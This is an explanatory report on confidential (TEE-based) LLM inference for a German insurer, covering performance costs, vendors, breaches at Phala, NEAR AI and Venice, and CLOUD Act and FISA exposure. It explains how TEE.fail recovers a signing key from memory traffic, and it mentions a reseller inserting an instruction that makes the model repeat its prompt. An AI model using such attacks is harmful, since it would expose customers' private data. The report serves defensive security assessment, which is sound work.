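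The insurer's performance loss would probably be higher than the headline figure. Eight GPUs working on one model have to exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and when the answer is short, this exchange makes up a larger share of the total work. The loss was 10.1% with 1,024-token prompts and 512-token answers, and 3.9% with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. Neither matches a 6,000-token file with a 500-token summary, but a loss of 4% to 13% seems more likely than 1% to 3%.

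On one GPU, encrypting the text costs almost nothing, and the delay comes from sending commands. The processor has to launch each calculation on the GPU, which took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, or about 12 more. Asad and Grunseid built an artificial decode step with 181 launches to see how this adds up:

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, a gap of 3.7. At 12 microseconds each, the 181 launches explain only about 60% of that gap, and the paper doesn't account for the other 1.5 milliseconds. It describes 12 microseconds as a floor and reports 31 per launch when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode, but at 31 microseconds the launches would add 5.6 milliseconds, more than the measured gap. Each launch would have to take about 20 microseconds longer to produce that gap.

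The step also copied a result back to the processor, but in a similar test that took only about 5 microseconds. The formula was more accurate on a real engine. The researchers calculated that vLLM made about 185 launches per step with a 9-billion-parameter model, which predicts 2.2 milliseconds, and they measured 2.3. The formula is a useful rule of thumb, but it is less exact than the paper suggests.

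The engine can avoid most of this overhead by recording the whole sequence of launches once and replaying it with a single command. In the artificial test, this reduced the gap from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09. Confidential mode also stops an ordinary engine from copying each token's result from the GPU to the processor while the next step runs, so the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed nearly all of the loss, but serving engines did not yet include this change as standard.

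An operator that ignores these details and gets 39% less work from each GPU would need 64% more GPUs to serve the same customers, compared with about 3% more at the better figure. A customer who hears that confidential computing is too expensive should ask how the operator has configured it.

Some techniques work poorly in confidential mode at any setting. Confidential mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly, which makes it harder to run prefill on one server and decode on another. Moving the KV cache to cheaper memory is also slow. Copying the claims file's 1.97 gigabytes would take about 0.04 seconds normally and 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in confidential mode, depending on which of the paper's measurements applies. Asad and Grunseid did not measure serving across several machines or attestation time, and did not test whether the protection works.

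### Who offers it in late 2026

Cohere already sells confidential inference. On 16 September 2026, it added the encrypted option to Model Vault, its service with dedicated machines for each customer. Its director of serving inference told Kerner there was no additional charge, but Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the product as a beta with separate pricing, so the insurer should get the price in writing.

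Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced private inference on 29 September and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it. OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity it needs and has given no date for general release. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), the product is in alpha and has no published price.

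Faisal writes that prompts stay encrypted while the hardware processes them, presumably meaning that nothing outside the protected hardware can read them. Whether OpenAI publishes the source code behind its measurements matters a lot to the insurer. If it doesn't, customers can verify that OpenAI is running a program it has approved, but not what that program does with their files.

OpenAI also wants to keep looking for abuse. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without giving the provider broad access to user data. The company's companion system, Private Safety Processing, lets automated software examine related requests. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but doesn't receive the text. An insurer's claims file about a poisoning could still set off an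 alert, and the insurer would have to explain it or choose to share the file.

An article on 凤凰网 describes Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, as part of the same trend. But Anthropic's safeguards protect copies stored after the answer, whereas OpenAI's Private Inference protects the prompt while the model is processing it. An intruder on an ordinary serving machine could therefore still read the claims file under Anthropic's safeguards.

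Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs also addresses protecting data in use, but it describes a design with no product or price. The paper gives as much attention to protecting model weights as to protecting prompts, so a model maker could adopt only the part that protects its weights and still decrypt customers' prompts at the gateway.

The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta were all running confidential computing for AI in production by December 2025. These systems began with the companies' own consumer products, so they are better evidence that the approach works at scale than that an insurer can buy it. The essay also warns that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring.

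Among smaller hosts, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use TEEs to stand out from competitors. Miller estimates that 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic goes to TEE-based providers, which would be at most 125 billion tokens a day. Such a small share gives little sign that customers insist on the protection.

### Which hosts can provide it

Any of the four kinds of host can offer confidential inference, but only if it has suitable processors and GPUs and turns the feature on.

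An LLM provider can offer confidential computing through its API, as Cohere does, so the customer doesn't have to run a server. If the provider rents its machines from cloud companies, those companies can no longer read prompts from memory. OpenAI could stop six infrastructure companies from reading the claims file this way, provided the protected program runs on all of their machines. The provider still writes the code, so the insurer needs the end-to-end check and some way to have that code inspected.

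Shared AI factories have the most obvious use for confidential computing, since they bring together all three parties. NVIDIA's design runs on Kubernetes, which many of these sites already use, and could let a factory offer closed models whose makers would otherwise refuse to hand over the weights. The insurer should ask where the encryption ends. If an SAP application in Munich received the claims file in plaintext before passing it to a protected model, SAP's staff might be able to read it there.

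Sovereign AI factories can use the same design for serving models. It is less suited to training, their main purpose, which lost 10% to 13% of its performance even on a single server. Large training jobs run on many servers and normally rely on network cards that read GPU memory directly, which confidential mode blocks. A public computing centre might therefore keep confidential mode off for most users and reserve a few machines for sensitive work.

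On a neocloud's bare metal, the insurer would have to create the confidential VM itself. The server's firmware has to allow this, but the neocloud controls the firmware, and some providers may never have tested the setting. If this works, the neocloud's staff can no longer read the insurer's prompts by using the server's management controller to get into the host software. The insurer also chooses the serving program and writes its own list of approved measurements, so it doesn't need to rely on a model maker's or operator's account of what the code does. It has to keep the program up to date, and it still has to trust the chip makers and anyone who can open the rack.

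## How confidential inference has failed

A host that sells confidential inference can offer the insurer a short argument: the attestation is valid, so the operator cannot read the claims file. The conclusion follows only if six things are true:

1. Only the genuine hardware holds the key that signs the attestation.
2. The chip is where the host says it is.
3. The code that the hardware measured is the code that someone reviewed.
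4. That code has no flaw an intruder can exploit.
5. Only the code in the trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt the prompt, and only the customer can decrypt the answer.
6. Someone checks the evidence before sending the file.

Since September 2025, researchers or attackers have found a counterexample to each of the six items. Even if the insurer were 95% sure of each item and its doubts were independent, it should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion (0.95⁶).

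### Stealing the signing key

Anyone who copies a processor's signing key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* how to extract such a key with equipment costing under $1,000. They put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic, using secondhand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at around $170,000.

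Server chips from Intel and AMD encrypt the data they send to memory, but they do so deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Intel made the change to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

A spy can't decrypt a value just by watching it, but can recognise it when it comes back. Signing programs make this useful. To sign a report, the program picks a secret random number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, each time looking up an entry in a small table. Suppose it takes 4 bits at a time, so the table has 16 entries. The attacker learns the ciphertext of each entry and matches every later lookup against that list, which gives away 4 bits. For a 256-bit number, 64 lookups reveal all of *k*. The signature itself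 contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *z* is the hash of the signed report, *d* is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number. Once the attacker has *k*, the only unknown is *d*:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*

A single signature is therefore enough to recover the key. Chuang and colleagues took a key this way from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust, and could then sign any report on any computer. They could also present an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. Using the key and the GPU attestation, they ran a front end for a language model that passed attestation without a TEE protecting it. A proxy that checked only these signatures would have sent the claims file to a server whose operator could read everything.

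Two related attacks on SGX, an older Intel TEE, had become public shortly before. WireTap also used under $1,000 of equipment to record memory traffic and steal a signing key, but only on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Battering RAM used a module that KU Leuven priced at less than 50 euros to redirect memory addresses, which let the researchers read and change protected memory.

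In response to these attacks, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its TEE. Intel (2025) similarly pointed out that WireTap and Battering RAM assume an adversary with direct access to the hardware. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

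The reply is consistent with what the chip makers had published, but many customers use server TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator, and these TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

### A cheaper attack in 2026

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that uses an interposer costing under $200 to build. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that processors using these technologies can't verify that encrypted memory holds the latest value. DDRop makes a memory module silently ignore a write command. The processor later reads the old value, which still decrypts correctly, and continues as if the update had happened.

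The researchers gained control of a protected virtual machine's memory by dropping the right updates on an Intel machine. They read the memory's contents and overwrote the launch measurement, the record of what software the virtual machine started with, so that a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. They demonstrated the reading only in Intel's default mode. The team says that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system, and that earlier attacks could only read from it. They said they were releasing the board designs and attack code, so other people will not have to develop their own.

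### Proving where a chip is

An attacker can forge a report without access to the server that will process the claims file. A dishonest operator could buy one server of the right type, extract its key in a workshop, and use the key to sign reports for ordinary machines elsewhere. Guards at the data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the operator owns the server. The customer needs evidence of who holds the chip and where it is, as well as what code it has loaded.

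Standard attestation often lacks this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three largest clouds. The essay is by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

| Service | Does the evidence show that the machine belongs to the cloud company? | What the customer still can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, confidential VMs | No | How Google built the firmware, because the source is closed |
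| Microsoft Azure, confidential VMs | Yes, through a Microsoft certificate | Whether Microsoft's own layer of software matches the source it published |
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes, through Amazon's signature | That Amazon's staff stay out, because Nitro doesn't encrypt memory |

The author claims that running Google's published firmware in a basement can produce a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie its reports to its own machines. Its managed service, Confidential Space, already adds a Google signature but runs only containers.

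Intel has published a more general remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the chip with a particular identifier, and the customer checks that statement along with the attestation. Resetting the chip gives it a new identifier, so reports forged under the old one stop matching. A neocloud or an AI factory could use the scheme as easily as Google could, but the tools for it had not shipped when the essay appeared.

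Some TEE companies have set up their own checks that a chip is in a known data centre. Phala had responded to WireTap by moving from SGX to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, which TEE.fail also defeated. After TEE.fail, it promoted a location check called Proof-of-Cloud and told its users they didn't need to do anything. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which customers accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. Either check makes it harder to forge an attestation in a workshop, but the customer then has to trust whoever confirmed the location.

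### Who could attack the insurer's own server

To read the claims file out of a genuine TEE, an attacker needs both physical access to the machine and control of the software beneath the TEE. In TEE.fail, for example, the researchers had to modify the operating system so that it placed the secrets on the one memory module they could watch. The attack is short enough to carry out during a maintenance visit, since it takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) and about 15 minutes according to the essay on physical integrity.

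| Host | Who can touch the machine | Who controls the software beneath the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| LLM provider API | Technicians of the cloud company, the landlord or the model maker | The cloud company, or the model maker if it rents bare metal |
| Sovereign AI factory | The public computing centre's technicians and contractors | The computing centre |
| Shared AI factory in Munich | Polarise's technicians | T-Systems |
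| Neocloud, bare metal | The neocloud's and the landlord's technicians | The tenant, unless the neocloud takes over through the management controller |

The Munich factory splits the two powers between companies, so an attacker there would need an accomplice or a stolen login. A sovereign factory usually holds both, which matters if the insurer is worried about the sponsoring state.

Some racks are also harder to reach than others. The essay on physical integrity describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, and argues that a physical attack there would involve too many people to stay secret. That seems right for an attack by an outsider. Neoclouds may be much less secure, since Patrick Wendell of Databricks met some that lacked a basic understanding of physical security. Even so, a technician with an interposer is unlikely to steal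 an ordinary insurer's data. A forged report from an unknown operator is a more realistic worry, because the operator can take its time forging it on its own property.

### Servers that were not running the reviewed code

An intruder read prompts at Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Dragos had planted secrets that exposed the theft. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which should be used only for testing. The intruder also had to get into systems outside the TEE and, according to Miller, who cites Phala's incident report, did so through the company's monitoring dashboard.

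Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier warned Phala of similar problems, in which customers' traffic passed through software left in development bypass mode. Phala lost most of its traffic because of the lapse. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after 11 November.

Phala's second incident in six months involved a flaw in the service customers use to manage their confidential VMs. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that on 1 June an attacker used the flaw to change other people's machines, adding a script that may have read their secrets after the machines had decrypted them. Phala fixed the flaw, and its *Post-Mortem* (2026) adds that the company undid every unauthorised change and banned the accounts involved. The management service was outside the protected memory but could change what ran inside it. A customer who had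 last checked the attestation in May would have had no warning.

A host may also be able to add code that the customer cannot check. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that its operating system runs. The BadAML research showed that such programs can read and change a confidential VM's private memory. According to the essay on physical integrity, Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so a customer has nothing to compare them with.

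### A flaw in the reviewed code

NEAR AI's servers were running the intended code. But an intruder exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the serving engine inside the TEE, and ran code on one inference server, according to the company's incident report (NEAR AI, 2026). On 8 November, the intruder could have observed the requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

Miller traces the breach to two mistakes. SGLang has an administrative function that can run incoming data as code. Operators are meant to put it behind a password, but NEAR AI never set one. A bug in NEAR AI's proxy then let an outside request reach that function. NEAR AI publishes its configurations so that anyone can verify what is running, and a customer who checked could have confirmed that the server matched a configuration with no password.

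The intruder then reached systems outside the TEE and took more data from them. NEAR AI confirmed the loss of account details for about 100 users, and of chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. From inside the TEE, the intruder could have seen only what passed through one server during the attack. If the insurer had sent files to that server on 8 November, the intruder could have read them. An old chat archive kept outside the TEE would have exposed months of the insurer's files.

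NEAR AI published its report within a day and described the limits of the technology accurately, but it left a good deal out. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company had not said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server, though it had told users who had not heard from it that they need not do anything. NEAR AI also had not said whether the server handled any chats from the browser maker Brave, which runs some of its assistant's chats in NEAR AI's TEE. NEAR AI gives 8 November as the day of possible exposure, but Miller puts the attack between 6 and 8 November.

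The choice of SGLang as the engine should have prompted extra care. SC Media's *Significant security flaws flagged in LangSmith, SGLang* had already reported vulnerabilities in the engine that could let attackers run code remotely.

### Whose key encrypts the answer

Venice resells private inference. The customer's request includes a public key, and the program in the TEE uses that key to encrypt the answer. The format Venice uses puts the key in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time.

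The security researcher KTibow reported, and Miller explains, that an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answer. They would learn the diagnosis from the insurer's summary. In a post on X, KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat everything it had been sent, so the answer would also contain the prompt, including the password.

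A reseller could replace the public key of the customer's software without breaking the prompt's encryption or forging an attestation. Miller presents this as a weakness that someone could exploit, not as a theft that took place. The customer's software could prevent it by sealing its public key inside the encrypted message, where a reseller can't replace it.

NEAR AI designed the format, and Phala kept it as an option for older software, so the mistake wasn't limited to one company. An insurer that uses a reseller should ask for proof that the reseller can't change the key, because a website's claim of "end-to-end encryption" isn't enough.

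### What the auditors missed

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, a 2025 audit by the security firm zkSecurity. It covered dstack, the layer NEAR AI and Phala build on, but most of the later failures arose in what the companies added to dstack or how they configured it. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of has a bug bounty that covers this software, so outsiders who find a flaw have little reason beyond goodwill to report it.

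Volunteers do most of the reviewing, and they came close to finding the attacker's route. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control functions had no password. In September they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those functions from outside access. They missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. The company says its audits "recorded the open door" but missed the steps the attacker took.

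Four volunteer reviews after March covered the code containing the Venice weakness but did not find it. Miller did one of those reviews, so he is a credible source on how easy the weakness was to miss. Reviewers of a TEE tend to look for ways the host could change the measured code. The reply key was part of an ordinary message, so the measurements would have been correct even if someone had swapped it.

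Larger companies have paid for more thorough reviews. The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages and found that Meta's software accepted old attestation reports indefinitely, so someone who had once extracted a key from a machine could have kept using it. Meta has since fixed this. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds as a serious problem.

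The program that checks attestations also needs an audit. *Phala-Network*, a list of security advisories, includes a January 2026 flaw in Phala's library for checking them. The library failed to verify the identity of the Intel component that signs reports, so its checks would not have shown a customer that a report was genuine.

A small company called sol pbc makes a journal app that carefully checks confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud before sending any work to a model there. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) explain that the app verifies signed evidence from the AMD processor, the GPU and a component that records what the machine booted. The expected values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company can't quietly change what the app will accept. If any check fails, the app sends nothing, and it has no fallback to a less secure route.

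A check like this would probably have rejected Phala's server, if the bypass mode showed up in the evidence. It would have accepted NEAR AI's, because the vulnerable engine was the approved one. The insurer can test its own software by asking the host to put a spare server into developer mode and then trying to send it a dummy file.

### Whether the technology failed

Defenders of confidential computing can point out that none of the failures at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice involved breaking the hardware. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the Phala theft, and the cause he reports supports him. The intruder at NEAR AI would have seen the same prompts on an ordinary server, so the TEE did not make the exposure worse. NVIDIA's threat model had already listed flaws in the serving program as something its design does not protect against.

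That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the insurer buys a whole service, not just a processor. These three companies specialise in private inference and compete on it, yet they left a bypass switched on, forgot a password and put a key outside the encryption. A telecoms operator that adds confidential mode to an existing AI factory will probably make mistakes too. Running a TEE properly is evidently hard, and a customer who can't judge how well the host does it should discount the protection.

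Critics can also overstate how often confidential inference fails. Miller observes that OpenRouter's removals apparently hit TEE providers out of proportion to their tiny share of its traffic. But traffic share is a poor basis for comparison because a small provider can be breached as easily as a large one, and a single case is weak evidence of the rate. NEAR AI's mistake may also have drawn publicity partly because NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations, which let outsiders trace the mistake. With most hosts, outsiders would have to take the host's word for what happened.

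TEE.fail and DDRop are different because the hardware itself failed. An operator with a soldering iron can defeat a protection that vendors sell as keeping the operator out, and chips now in use will stay vulnerable to TEE.fail for as long as they run. Confidential computing still offers substantial protection against a remote administrator or an intruder with a stolen login, since neither can attach anything to a memory module. When the threat is a dishonest operator who owns the building, the insurer should treat a valid attestation as a reason for more confidence, not as proof.

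## Sovereignty as location, ownership, operation and legal reach

A court or an intelligence agency may order even an honest operator with well-run machines to hand over the claims file. Hosts that want to reassure customers about this often call themselves sovereign. The word has several meanings, and a host can be sovereign in one sense but not another.

### Five questions behind one word

The European Commission's research centre defines EU digital sovereignty as the "capacity to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain", according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a proposed law. That may be a sensible aim for a continent, but it doesn't tell an insurer who can get at its files. Five narrower questions are more useful:

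- Where are the data? (Data residency is the requirement that they be stored and processed in a named territory.)
- Who owns the host?
- Who administers it?
- Which states can compel someone to hand over the data?
- Who can cut off the chips, software or models that the host needs?

Suppose the insurer is German and is comparing four hosts.

| | Microsoft's cloud in Frankfurt | Deutsche Telekom's factory in Munich | Nebius's data centre in Finland | An EU-funded AI factory |
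|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Germany | Germany | Finland | The host country |
| Owner | An American company | A German company with a large American subsidiary | A Dutch company with American subsidiaries | Public bodies |
| Administrator | Microsoft | T-Systems and its partners | Nebius | A public computing centre |
| States that can compel access | Germany and the United States | Germany, possibly the United States | Finland, the Netherlands, probably the United States | The host country |
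| States that can cut off supply | United States | United States, for chips and some software | United States, for chips | United States, for most chips |

The insurer can use the risk of compelled access to choose between the four, and that risk depends mostly on two American laws. Data residency doesn't help because all four are in the EU.

### Possession, custody or control

American investigators in a drug case served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused to produce those it kept on a server in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) in March 2018, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case a month later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of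 communications and records* (2021) contains the new rule, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

The rule applies to providers of electronic communications and of "remote computing service". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the Act, quotes the legal definition of remote computing service, which includes offering the public "computer storage or processing services". An LLM provider API probably qualifies because it processes customers' text for a fee, and a neocloud probably does too. A provider can hand over only the data it has, which is another reason to want ZDR. However, a court may order a provider to stop deleting data, as one ordered OpenAI to do.

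The Act doesn't define control. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*, looked at how American courts had interpreted the same phrase in the rules on evidence. They describe two kinds of control, legal and day-to-day, and conclude that enough of either will usually do. Their examples involve an American company and data in Britain:

- If the British office is a branch or a wholly owned subsidiary, the American company almost certainly has control.
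- If it owns only part of the British company, the share matters. Hemmings and colleagues borrow a guideline from banking law, which treats 25% of the voting shares as control and presumes that less than 5% is not.
- If the two companies have no ownership link but share a board and a chief executive, a court may still find control.
- If the American company is a contractor that routinely handles the British company's personnel data, it can have control without owning any of the data.
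- If the contractor could get into a database but has little or no actual access, it may not.

This prediction is based on other areas of law, and it may overstate the Act's reach. Courts demand more from a party to a lawsuit than from an outsider, and a cloud provider is usually an outsider.

A country's courts can also order a foreign company with a local branch to produce records it holds abroad. In the 1980s an American grand jury investigating drug money ordered the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, to produce records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign law forbade this, and the court held it in contempt. An appeals court weighed the two countries' interests and ruled for the investigators.

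### Section 702 after its lapse

The other law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets American intelligence agencies require providers to hand over the communications of non-Americans abroad. No judge approves the individual targets. According to a legal opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for Germany's interior ministry, a secret court certifies the general conditions once a year, and the agencies need no search warrant for each demand. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports the opinion's overall conclusion that this access extends to data in European data centres.

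Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire and providers must still obey them. The FISA court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, which calculates that this approval ends on 17 March 2027.

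Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) noted in July that no court had tested this arrangement, but a provider that challenged it would probably lose. In 2008 the same secret court enforced an order that had outlived an earlier surveillance law with similar wording. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

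Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a push to renew the law through the annual defence bill. On 18 November it was still unclear whether the bill would include the renewal. If Congress does not renew the law, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would help the insurer's German claimants, but the reform that civil liberties groups want would not, because it requires a warrant only for searches of Americans' communications.

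The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, or roughly one for every 23,000 people outside the United States. They select targets by phone number or email address, so an ordinary claims file is unlikely to interest them. But a ZDR agreement protects less against this collection than against a warrant for stored data, because the agencies can require a provider to help collect communications as they arrive.

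Section 702 also reaches a wide range of companies. Its 2024 renewal (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*) extended it to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include a data-centre landlord. Germany's data protection authorities, summarising an American law professor's opinion, add that even a minor communications service may bring all of a company's data under the law (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2022).

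### The limits that providers cite, and the EU's rules

Providers usually answer that American investigators can't take data at will. To get the content of communications under the CLOUD Act, investigators must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a specific crime, and they must describe the data they want. Bulk collection is not allowed. The Justice Department calls these requirements "perhaps the toughest in the world" in a paper meant to reassure foreign governments, so the claim deserves some skepticism. The requirements do limit warrants, but they don't apply to surveillance under section 702.

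The Justice Department also insists that the Act gave it no new power. Hemmings and colleagues mostly agree, because at least five federal courts had already rejected Microsoft's view. But one appeals court had accepted it, and within that court's jurisdiction the Act plainly changed the law for data stored abroad.

A provider can ask a judge to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for this, but it covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain has. Otherwise the judge weighs the two countries' interests case by case, and the provider can lose. A US court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia for failing to comply with a subpoena, even though the bank argued that complying would break foreign secrecy law.

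By contrast, Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises a foreign court's order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which the foreign government asks the local authorities to obtain the evidence. Article 48 is not a complete bar, however. The European Commission told the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case that a transfer might also be lawful if it served important public interests or a company's compelling legitimate interests.

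The GDPR protects the diagnosis, which is personal data, but probably not the database password. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has filled part of that gap by requiring cloud providers to guard against unlawful foreign access to non-personal data. If an American court order conflicts with European law, the provider decides whether to comply, and the insurer has no say. The provider risks contempt of court in America if it refuses, or a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover in Europe if it complies.

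### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but has to comply with valid ones.

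This was an accurate description of American law, although some people took it as a confession. Any other American provider would have had to give the same answer.

Six days later Microsoft announced new options for European customers. Staff in Europe would approve and monitor remote access by engineers outside Europe, and customers could keep encryption keys on hardware outside Microsoft's control. The company also promoted partner clouds that run its software but have other owners, including Bleu in France, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, and Delos in Germany, an SAP subsidiary.

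These options change who administers the host and, with the partner clouds, who owns it. None of them provides the guarantee the senators asked for. Customer-held keys protect stored files, but a model still has to read the claims file to summarise it. The partner clouds come closest to that guarantee, because an order served on Microsoft would have to reach data on hosts that another company owns and runs.

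### Whether a domestic host puts data beyond foreign states

"A domestic host puts our data beyond foreign states" is true for the German insurer only if all of the following hold:

1. Every copy of the file stays in Germany, including logs and backups.
2. No company that controls the data is subject to a foreign court.
3. No foreign supplier has routine access to the data.
4. If a foreign order conflicts with German law, the host obeys German law.
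5. Foreign states neither steal the data nor ask Germany for them.

The Munich factory can satisfy the first condition if all the partners keep their logs there. Ownership is harder to judge because Deutsche Telekom also owns most of T-Mobile US. The law firm Skadden (2019) wrote that the CLOUD Act covers all email and cloud storage providers with US-based operations. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, similarly says the act covers companies that do business in the United States.

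A court would probably be more cautious about claiming jurisdiction over a foreign company. According to the Justice Department, jurisdiction depends on how far the company has directed its own business at the United States. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a subsidiary's business in California was not enough to let a court there hear a case about the German carmaker's conduct in Argentina.

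American investigators could instead serve an order on T-Mobile US. In 2007 a court made an American subsidiary produce its German parent's documents, because the two companies had overlapping management and the subsidiary had obtained documents from the parent before. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive has also chaired T-Mobile US's board, so there is overlapping management here too. But there is no sign that T-Mobile US ever handles data from the Munich factory, so this is a weak way to reach that data. An order against Deutsche Telekom itself would be much more dangerous, because a parent almost certainly controls the data of a subsidiary such as T-Systems.

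The factory's American chips matter less for disclosure than people often assume. NVIDIA makes the GPUs and their firmware but doesn't hold the customers' data, so it couldn't produce the claims file if ordered to. To reach the file through the firmware, the American government would need NVIDIA to ship a sabotaged update, which the CLOUD Act doesn't empower the government to demand. NVIDIA has said publicly that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. The insurer can't verify this, but it's unlikely that anyone would risk sabotaging firmware to read an ordinary insurance claim.

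Management software is a more realistic problem. If vCluster or ServiceNow only supplies programs that T-Systems runs, the supplier has no more control over the data than NVIDIA does. If the supplier's engineers log in every week to administer the system, it resembles the contractor that routinely handles someone else's personnel data. A supplier whose engineer joins a supervised repair session once a year is somewhere in between.

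Nebius fails the second condition more clearly. Its parent company is Dutch, but its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York, it has data centres in New Jersey and Missouri, and it sells to large American customers. An American court would probably find these ties enough for jurisdiction, at least in a case connected with that business. Nebius's data centre in Finland would then be in much the same position as the Bank of Nova Scotia's branch in the Bahamas.

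Nebius could reduce what its American subsidiaries control by stopping its American staff from logging in to European machines, but this wouldn't help if the order went to the Dutch parent. The type of service would make more difference. A Token Factory customer relies on Nebius to run the engine and keep any logs, so Nebius has something to hand over. If a bare-metal tenant encrypts its disks with its own keys, Nebius can hand over little except encrypted disks.

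The fifth condition fails for every host. Germany and the United States assist each other in criminal cases, so American investigators can ask German authorities to obtain the file from Munich. This can take many months, and the German authorities apply German law. Foreign states can therefore still obtain data from a domestic host, but a German judge may have to review the request first. That review is a useful safeguard, particularly since no judge reviews individual demands under section 702. It doesn't protect against spies, who bypass the legal process.

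### The state at home

The insurer's own government can still obtain its data from a domestic host. German prosecutors can seize data from a host, normally with a judge's order. Since 2021, courts have also been able to delay telling the suspect and forbid the host to reveal the seizure. Germany's intelligence services can secretly intercept communications with the approval of a special commission instead of an ordinary court.

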